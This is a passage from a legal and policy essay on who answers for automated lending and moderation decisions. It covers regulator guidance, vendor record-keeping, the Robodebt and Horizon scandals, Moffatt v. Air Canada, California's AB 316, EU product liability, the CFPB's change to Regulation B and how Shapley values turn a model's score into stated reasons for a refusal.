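Mills then reported that no firm had asked for a different model of accountability, though firms did want clearer guidance on complying with the existing one. *The Mills Review*, by the law firm CMS, noted that the meaning of "reasonable steps" remained an open question. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

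On November 24 the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, so there is little doubt in the UK about who must answer. If the standard for what they must do is vague, though, managers can't be sure they have met it, and the regulator may be unable to prove a breach.

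Platforms face a much narrower rule. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager who is responsible for its replies to Ofcom's requests for information. That manager can commit an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure a proper reply. This duty does not cover decisions to remove posts.

### The OCC's framework and its critics

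On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its bank examiners in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what US law had called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even ordinary software.

The OCC (2026) divides the framework into sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It suggests that banks could apply stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the software. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is sensible for lending, where a crude rule can lead to as many refusals as a neural network.

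The framework creates no duties for banks, however, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework also mainly covers generative AI and software agents. For a conventional model that predicts default, examiners would use *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC and two other regulators issued in April.

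Better Markets criticised the framework on November 23. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports objections from Phillip Basil, the group's director of economic growth and financial stability. Basil said the OCC had skipped the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks, including those from AI. He also called the guidance inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

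The text supports most of the first objection, though it does address accountability. The oversight heading covers who monitors a system and "who is accountable for its use", and one component is titled "Governance & Accountability". Under that component, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and assign responsibilities, which leaves them free to name nobody. Neither the OCC's executive summary nor Morrison Foerster's account of the component states that final responsibility rests with the board.

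The OCC could fairly reply that a document with no binding rules isn't the place to restate banks' existing obligations, which still apply. Separate OCC guidelines set standards for the boards of large banks. The OCC has proposed raising the threshold for those guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of banks covered from 45 to four, according to the Woodstock Institute's *Comment letter* opposing the change. Still, one sentence about the board would have helped examiners, who will ask banks who answers for their software.

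Basil's second objection is weaker. The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate risk category and doesn't require banks to decide separately how much SI risk they will accept. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, boards may still do so. These statements are compatible, though a bank could reasonably wonder whether its examiner would prefer that it did.

The OCC also discloses in a footnote that it used SI to prepare the framework and that "a human", whom it doesn't name, reviewed, edited and approved the content. But James Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, so readers know whom to ask.

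### When the vendor has the evidence

A named manager can't explain a refusal without evidence, and the vendor may have most of it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov, describes this problem in the European Union. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped a particular result. Vendors also update their models, so software a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

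Better Markets would require lenders to keep the inputs, versions and decision records needed to reconstruct any decision. For a loan refusal, the following records would provide most of the necessary information.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with a log of changes | Vendor | Whether an update caused the refusal |
| Inputs, exactly as the model received them | Lender or vendor | Whether a wrong or irrelevant fact affected the score |
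| Score | Lender and vendor | How close the applicant was to approval |
| Threshold, who approved it, when and why | Lender | Who decided to refuse people at this level of risk |
| Overrides by staff | Lender | Whether anyone could change a result, and how often they did |
| Complaints and the response to each | Lender | When the lender should have known of a problem |

The lender has to save the inputs when it makes the decision, because a credit report ordered six months later will contain different information. Inputs can also reveal the source of an unfair result. According to Better Markets, the disputed input in the Earnest settlement was the loan default rate at each applicant's college. An investigator who had only the scores might have noticed that Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower without learning why.

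A lender can secure the vendor's share of these records by contract. It should require the vendor to:

- announce each update in advance and log what changed
- keep every version it has used on applicants, in a form that the lender can run again
- supply the records of a disputed decision within a few days and at no extra charge
- let regulators and independent auditors examine the model in confidence
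- continue to do all this after the contract ends, with a copy held by a third party in case the vendor goes out of business.

The contract should also specify how long the vendor must keep the records. US credit rules require a lender to keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after it notifies the applicant of its decision, but a borrower has five years to sue for credit discrimination. A lender that deletes everything after 25 months may follow the retention rule and still be unable to explain its decision in court. Five years is a better minimum, with an extension for any open dispute.

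Vendors will object that the records would expose their trade secrets. Confidential inspection mostly deals with this, since a borrower needs to know why the lender refused her, not how to build the model. Privacy is a more serious objection because five years of financial records would attract thieves. The lender should restrict access to the records and delete them on time.

A small lender, such as a community bank, can't dictate terms to a vendor many times its size. A regulator could help by directly requiring vendors to keep evidence. The UK has a scheme for overseeing technology companies that are critical to its financial system. Vixio's *Lawmakers Warn UK's AI Oversight in Financial Services is Too Passive* notes that regulators there have made clear that this oversight doesn't reduce the financial firm's own accountability. Likewise, requiring vendors to keep records shouldn't reduce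 the lender's own responsibility for them.

### One refusal, with and without the records

Suppose a woman who has just moved house applies for a loan on May 14. The lender's model puts her risk of default at 9%, and the lender refuses her because its limit is 8%. She complains in November.

If the lender has the records, an analyst can see that the vendor replaced version 11 of the model with version 12 on May 2. The model received her correct income and payment history, and that she had lived at her address for two months. When the analyst changes the two months to three years and runs the application through version 12 again, the estimate falls to 6%. Version 11 gives 6% in both cases, so the update made her recent move a reason for refusal.

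The other records show what people did. The head of credit risk had approved the 8% limit in January. The vendor announced the update on April 25, and a manager accepted it the same day without testing it. By the end of June, six other people who had just moved had complained. The lender can now tell the woman why it refused her, reconsider her application, look for others like it, and question the manager who accepted the update.

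The rerun doesn't prove that the model was wrong to count the move against her, since people who have just moved may default more often. The lender would need repayment data on similar borrowers to find out, but it now knows what to check.

Now suppose the lender kept only her application and a copy of its letter. The vendor has moved on to version 14 and deleted version 12. An analyst orders a new credit report, runs the application through the current model and gets 7%, which would mean approval. Nobody can tell whether the vendor fixed a fault, her credit improved or an employee made a typing error in May. The lender may be telling the truth when it says it can't explain the refusal. To an outsider, this looks like a responsibility gap, but anyone with the records could have found the cause in an afternoon.

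### Robodebt

The most important record may be about people rather than software. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to tell hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they owed it money. The scheme compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

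Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing. The fault was the decision to treat an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The software did the sum correctly, so even a perfect log of its calculations would have shown no malfunction.

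In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, then used emails, briefings and legal advice to trace how this happened. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that income averaging didn't fit the law. Early in 2015 officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards stated that no new legislation was needed.

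In her 2023 report, Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected this finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

A lender's record of who approved a threshold should include what that person knew at the time, including anything in draft. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the government draft advice that cast doubt on the scheme's legality, and officials never asked for a final version. A refused borrower can't compel witnesses and documents alone, as Holmes could, so a regulator or court needs the power to obtain these records for the borrower.

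### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A person who cannot see a computer system's records may lose a dispute even when the system is wrong. UK Post Office branches began using Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

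Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer and lost in 2007. The order to pay the Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him. A record of his complaints existed, but it didn't lead the Post Office to doubt its computer.

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a statute required the party relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer had worked properly. Parliament repealed the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical and said a defendant could still raise doubts. But subpostmasters had little evidence to support such doubts, because Fujitsu and the Post Office had the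 error records. The Post Office could get detailed transaction data from Fujitsu, but its contract limited the number of free requests. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that in many of the cases the Post Office had not obtained this data.

Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024 but did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice consulted on changing it, and on how to distinguish evidence generated by software from things like text messages and photographs. The consultation closed that April without changing the law, and reform would require legislation.

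Restoring the old rule in full could burden courts with proof about every routine device. As a compromise, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed that the party relying on a computer should first have to disclose records such as those of the computer's known faults. Lenders and platforms should have to meet a similar condition when they tell a customer that their system was working normally. If they can't produce the change log and records of known errors and complaints, a court or regulator has no good reason to believe them.

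## Ruling out "the AI did it" as a legal defence

Even with complete records, a borrower could lose in court if the lender could argue that its model had acted on its own. The best-known attempt at this kind of argument came from an airline.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still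 wouldn't refund the difference.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave out misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money.

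Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from Rivers's summary of the argument, though many later accounts, including the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), present it as the airline's own words. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

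Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal, and it provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, because the airline's web page contained the correct rule. A refused borrower has no published answer to check the lender's decision against.

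### California's AB 316, clause by clause

California has written Rivers's conclusion into statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section has three clauses and took effect on January 1, 2026.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. A credit model trained on old loans and a classifier trained on labelled posts both fit this definition. A rule that staff wrote, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, arguably falls outside it because the rule doesn't infer anything, but nobody could plausibly claim that such a rule had acted by itself.

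Clause (b) bans the autonomy defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that the plaintiff alleges caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reads this as covering the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a general model to the one that deploys it. If anybody sued the junior analyst who had 72 seconds for each refusal, the wording would cover her too, because she used the model.

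Clause (c) preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also lets a defendant present evidence of "the comparative fault of any other person or entity", so the court can divide responsibility between them.

Suppose the woman whose application failed because she had just moved house sues her lender in California. The lender could make some arguments but not others:

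| The lender's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The model taught itself to penalise house moves, so we aren't responsible | No |
| Her income was too low, so we would have refused her anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| We tested the update properly, and nobody could have expected this | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The vendor changed the model without telling us | Yes, as evidence of the vendor's fault |
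| She gave the wrong moving date on the form | Yes, as evidence of her own fault |

The foreseeability argument is close to the one that the law bars. In both, the lender points out that the model learned something by itself, but the lender can't treat that fact as a complete answer. It must also show that it took reasonable care and still couldn't have foreseen the problem, which lets the borrower question the lender's tests.

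Under clause (c), a California jury could also shift blame towards the borrower if the lender offers some evidence against them. Nguyen and colleagues observed the same shift towards victims in their mock jurors.

### Would the defence have worked anyway?

The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, told Governor Gavin Newsom in its *Request for Signature* (2025) that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so victims would get nothing if a company could blame it. The institute also expected that banning the defence would save years of motions and appeals. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records the institute's earlier complaint that courts took 25 years to decide that product liability law applied to Amazon's marketplace.

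The trade group Chamber of Progress objected that the bill put "the cart before the horse", because it limited what defendants could argue before the state had settled when people could sue. TechNet, another trade group, feared strict liability for any harm linked to AI. The committee replied that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. The committee seems to have been right, since a borrower must still prove every part of her claim.

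TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a better objection, that a court might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. On September 2, 2025, the Senate added clause (c), which addresses this concern. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents a day after the amendments. The final version passed by 38 to 0 and 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

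The autonomy defence probably wouldn't have worked. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone would, and Baker Botts calls it "always legally questionable". The most promising version would have relied on the rule that a careless defendant can escape liability if an independent event breaks the link between the carelessness and the harm. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains that courts would have decided case by case whether an AI's autonomy counts as such an event. A lender would have found this hard to argue if it had bought the model precisely for its ability to find patterns by itself.

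The same analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defence. The bill may matter more in future. The privacy committee predicted that an AI tool will eventually do something its owner didn't want and nobody can trace to a human design choice. A company would then be more tempted to blame the software, and without the bill, a court might be more sympathetic.

No court seems to have published a ruling applying AB 316 in the law's first eleven months. Defendants may have better arguments. Workday, for example, blames its customers' settings rather than its software's independence, and clause (c) allows a defendant to blame another company. The California Assembly notes that companies in AI cases have relied instead on free speech, on the federal law that protects websites (Section 230), or on gaps in the plaintiff's proof. AB 316 therefore removes an argument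 that few companies were using. It places almost no burden on careful companies, though, and it spares a borrower from paying a lawyer to defeat that argument.

### What a borrower or user must prove

AB 316 doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. The Children's Advocacy Institute compared it to the rule that a negligent owner can't blame a dangerous dog. But California makes even careful owners pay for dog bites, so a bite victim has an easier case than a refused borrower.

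Liability can be fault-based or strict. Under a fault-based rule such as negligence, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her loss. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless. American courts apply strict liability to some defective products, dangerous animals and unusually dangerous activities.

| | Under a fault rule | Under a strict rule |
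|---|---|---|
| The refused borrower must prove | The lender owed her a duty of care and carelessly chose, tested or ran the model, which caused her loss | The model had a defect that the rule covers, which caused her loss |
| The suspended user must prove | The platform owed the user a duty of care and was careless about wrongful suspensions, which caused the loss | The classifier had a defect that the rule covers, which caused the loss |
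| If the defendant was careful | The claim fails | The claim can still succeed |

The Assembly's analysis illustrates the fault rule with a hypothetical company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company skips tests of how the software handles construction zones. A car then speeds up at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by proving that the company skipped the tests, regardless of what the software did.

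Unlike the pedestrian, a refused borrower can't easily find out which tests the lender skipped, and she has lost only money. Courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes purely financial loss. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a bank had no duty under negligence law to take care in handling a homeowner's requests to change his loan. A lender could argue that it has even less of a duty to someone who has never been its customer. Moffatt avoided this problem because the tribunal found that an airline has a duty to give its customers accurate information.

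A suspended user in the United States is usually in a worse position. Section 230 protects platforms when they remove material in good faith, courts often treat moderation as a platform's own protected speech, and the terms of service usually let the platform close accounts.

Strict liability would help only if the law carefully defined what counts as a defect. If the lender in the earlier example had to pay $3,500 to each of the 728 good borrowers its cutoff turned away, it would owe about $2.5 million for using a cutoff that it may have good reason to use, and nobody could tell which rejected applicants should get the money. A workable rule would apply to errors that somebody can check, such as a record of a missed payment that never happened or an update that penalises house moves for no good reason. The lender would pay for those errors even if it had been careful.

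### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union adopted the strict approach for software in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. They can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving one, provided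 she shows that a defect is likely.

These rules would solve many of a refused borrower's problems, but the directive doesn't cover her loss. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. A woman who pays €3,500 more in interest because a faulty model refused her a cheaper loan therefore has no claim under the directive. The directive also mainly makes manufacturers liable, so she could not normally use it against a lender that bought its model from a vendor.

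A suspended user might do slightly better. Suppose a platform wrongly closes an account that held eight years of family photographs, a list of business customers and a shop that earned €600 a month. The lost income isn't covered, and neither is the customer list, because its owner used it professionally. The photographs might be covered if the software destroyed the only copies. Even then, the user would have to show that a safety defect in a product caused the loss. The platform could reply that it provides a service, or that the software deleted a closed account as it was supposed to.

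A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, including discrimination claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so borrowers in the EU depend on other laws, such as national rules on negligence and discrimination. Legislators could still adopt the directive's rules on evidence. If a lender failed to produce the model version behind a refusal, a court could then presume that the model was faulty, without extending strict liability to every financial loss.

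### When somebody must have meant it

Many anti-discrimination laws cover lending, but some of them require proof of intent. A lender that argues "nobody here meant to disadvantage this group" is denying something the borrower has to prove, not claiming that its AI acted autonomously, so AB 316 is little help. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked how claims that require intent would work when an AI caused the harm, but the bill leaves this unresolved. The difficulty became more prominent when Texas's own AI law took effect on the same day as AB 316. Baker Botts explains that the Texas law emphasises intentional misconduct more than harmful results.

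The largest recent change came in federal credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, sets the detailed rules in Regulation B, which had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an effects test to apply. The CFPB removed that statement in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, issued in April 2026 and effective July 21, 2026. The new text states that the Act doesn't provide for the test.

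### Approval rates of 60% and 42%

For example, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a lender for car loans. The lender's model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. With this many applicants, the gap is also about eight times as large as the usual chance variation, so luck can't plausibly explain it.

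Analysts then find that much of the gap comes from the model's use of how long people have lived at their address, because people in group B move more often. They rerun the applications through a version without that information:

| | With time at address | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 600 | 610 |
| Group B approved | 420 | 540 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Expected defaults | 41 | 47 |

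Under an effects test, a borrower or regulator would first point to the 0.70 and the practice that caused it. The lender could then defend itself by showing a legitimate business need, which it has, because time at address helps it predict defaults. But it would still lose if it could reasonably meet that need equally well in a less unequal way. It could do so here by dropping time at address, which would produce 130 more loans and six more defaults, a rate of just under 5%. The lender accepts risks of up to 8%, so these extra loans are worth making by its own standard.

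The test doesn't make every disparity unlawful. If the second version had led to 58 defaults, about 13% of the additional loans would have defaulted, and the lender would have had a good argument for keeping the original model.

Under an intent rule, the 0.70 shows only that the results were unequal. The borrower must also show that somebody meant to disadvantage group B. Software can't intend that, so she has to look at the people who chose, built and kept using the model. If a manager's email shows that the lender included time at address to screen out group B, she should win. If nobody ever compared the groups' approval rates, she will probably lose, even though the lender could have done so in an afternoon.

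The hardest case is a manager who saw the 0.70 and left the model alone because changing it was inconvenient. Knowing that a policy harms a group isn't enough to show intent, as Judge Lin explained when she dismissed the intent claims in *Mobley*. The borrower could use the manager's knowledge as evidence of a worse motive, but she would need other evidence too.

An intent rule gives lenders a reason not to test their models, because a test can create evidence against them that wouldn't otherwise exist. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that software intends its foreseeable consequences would reverse this incentive, but it remains a proposal. Under an effects test, a lender already has a reason to look for a fairer model before somebody else finds one.

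### The CFPB's reasons and its critics

The CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the Act, concluding that "on the basis of" doesn't refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). According to the law firm Winthrop, it also argued that the Supreme Court hasn't allowed effects claims under every law against discrimination. The agency accepted that people had relied on the old rule, but thought it more important that Regulation B match the statute.

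The change also carried out an executive order of April 2025, which told agencies to stop using effects tests. The order argued that such tests push businesses towards racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. This is a real risk if a lender tries to correct its ratio by applying different cutoffs to different groups. But in the example, the lender would drop one piece of information for everyone, and it would need to know applicants' groups only to measure the results.

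The most detailed criticism is *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. It points out that House and Senate committee reports from the 1970s show that Congress wanted the effects test to apply to credit. Federal agencies jointly endorsed effects claims in 1994, and Congress amended the Act several times without ruling them out. NCLC adds that the Supreme Court developed the test in employment cases under a law that also uses "on the basis of" or a similar phrase. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, but the CFPB adopted it.

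Both sides can draw on the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, *Inclusive Communities*. The Court allowed effects claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because every federal appeals court to consider the question had done so and Congress had left their decisions in place. The credit law has a similar history. But the Court also relied on wording that "refers to the consequences of actions", and the Act bars lenders and landlords from making housing "unavailable" to people because of their race. The credit law has no equally clear phrase. The CFPB therefore has the better argument from text and its critics the better one from history, but the current Supreme Court tends to give more weight to text.

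Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower can still ask a court to recognise effects claims under the Act itself. The National Fair Housing Alliance has also sued to overturn the rule, arguing that it conflicts with the Act, that 32 days was too short for public comment, and that the CFPB's acting director lacked the authority to issue it.

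### Claims that remain

Intentional discrimination is still unlawful, and the new rule expressly covers using a neutral-looking factor as a proxy if someone designed or applied it to disadvantage a protected group. A borrower might prove intent with emails, evidence that the lender treated two people with nearly identical files differently, or a record of who approved each factor and why. She can also sue under the Act if a lender deliberately targets a protected group with worse loans. The civil rights laws passed after the Civil War also allow claims about race, but they too require intent.

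A borrower may get less help from the regulator than before. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of unequal results to identify discrimination under the Act. That leaves evidence of intent, which few lenders put in writing and a model doesn't produce. Lenders must still send adverse action notices and keep records, so the borrower will have some evidence to start from.

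The Fair Housing Act still allows effects claims over home loans, including mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its own regulation on these claims, but NCLC argues that they would survive because the Supreme Court held that the statute itself allows them. If the lender in the example had used the same model for mortgages, its approval rates could support a federal claim.

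For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers can turn to state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong protections. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with unequal effects may be unlawful there, and Massachusetts's allegations against Earnest also concerned unequal effects. Whether the rejected car buyers in group B can do anything about the 0.70 therefore depends largely on their state.

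## Giving a refused borrower reasons that can be checked

The CFPB took the effects test out of Regulation B in 2026, but lenders must still tell refused borrowers why. For a borrower who can't afford a lawyer, the adverse action notice may be the only evidence she gets of how the lender decided.

### What a US lender must tell her

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the section of Regulation B that implements this part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets the rules for these notices. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, the notice must give the lender's name and address, state what the lender did, and name the federal agency that supervises it. The lender can include its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days to reply.

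A lender must give a refused borrower the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It can't just cite its internal standards or tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that says "We estimated your risk of default at 9%, and our limit is 8%" is honest about who made the decision, but it must also explain what produced the 9%.

Under the CFPB's official comments on the rule, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The comments also suggest that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

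Some lenders screen applicants with a model first and then have an employee review the file. If the model rejects an applicant, the reasons the lender gives her must come from the factors in the model. If she passes the model but the employee refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. A lender therefore can't blame its software for an employee's decision, or blame an employee for a refusal that came from the software.

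The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. This list doesn't replace the list of reasons for the refusal. An applicant's FICO score may be low because she has a short credit history, while the lender refused her because its own model marked her down for having just moved house.

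The weakest part of the federal rule is that a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Under the official comments, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Neither the Act nor Regulation B makes an exception for a lender whose model is too complicated to explain. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even if its algorithm prevents it from accurately identifying them.

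The CFPB's sample forms give lenders a checklist of common reasons. In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the agency warned that ticking the closest one breaks the law if it isn't the real reason (CFPB, 2024). For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably won't do, even if the lender thinks people in that profession tend to earn less. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, it probably has to disclose details such as the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history".

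The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own. The warning about ticking the closest reason also came from Regulation B's commentary. The CFPB amended that commentary with effect from July 21, 2026, according to its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, but that August its *Comment for 1002.9* still required lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal.

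Borrowers lost a clear statement from the regulator about how the rule applies to AI. The examples about professions and shopping don't appear in the official comments on notices, so a lender could now dispute them more easily. Lenders may also reasonably guess that the CFPB is now less interested in enforcing the rule where AI is involved.

### From a 9% estimate to a list of reasons

To write a notice for the woman it refused soon after she moved house, the lender has to work out which facts about her produced the 9% estimate.

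A common method of explaining a refusal uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's estimate for the borrower and its estimate for a reference applicant.

Suppose that only three of her inputs differ from the reference applicant's. She has lived at her address for two months, her credit card balances are at 50% of her limits, and she has recently made three applications for credit. The reference applicant, who is typical of everyone who applies, has lived at the same address for three years, uses 30% of the limits and has made one application. The lender can run the model on every mixture of the two:

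| Inputs taken from her file | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Time at address | 6% |
| Card balances | 5% |
| Recent applications | 5% |
| Time at address and card balances | 8% |
| Time at address and recent applications | 7% |
| Card balances and recent applications | 6% |
| All three | 9% |

The lender has to divide the five percentage points between 4% and 9% among the three inputs. Time at address adds two points if the lender swaps it in first, taking the estimate from 4% to 6%. But it adds three points if the borrower's card balances are already in, because in this model a recent move raises the estimate more for someone with high balances. Neither figure is uniquely right, so the method averages each input's contribution over all six possible orders.

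Time at address comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In one of the remaining two orders it follows card balances, and in the other it follows recent applications. Its Shapley value is therefore

(1/3)(6 − 4) + (1/6)(8 − 5) + (1/6)(7 − 5) + (1/3)(9 − 6) = 2.5 points.

The same calculation gives 1.5 points for card balances and 1 point for recent applications, and the three factors add up to 5 points. On a credit score, where higher is better, these would be negative contributions. The lender lists them in the notice from largest to smallest, as "length of residence, credit card balances, number of recent applications for credit".

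A real model may have hundreds of inputs, which give too many mixtures to run, so the software estimates the values from a sample of them. Some mixtures may also describe unlikely or impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year credit history.

### A different baseline gives different reasons

The lender chooses the reference applicant, called the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the woman with people it only just approved. Typically they have also moved within the past two months and made three recent applications, but they use only 30% of their card limits. In the table, the model gives such a person 7%.

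Now the lender has only two points to explain, and card balances, the only difference, account for both. Time at address accounts for none and disappears from the notice, although neither the model nor anything about the woman has changed.

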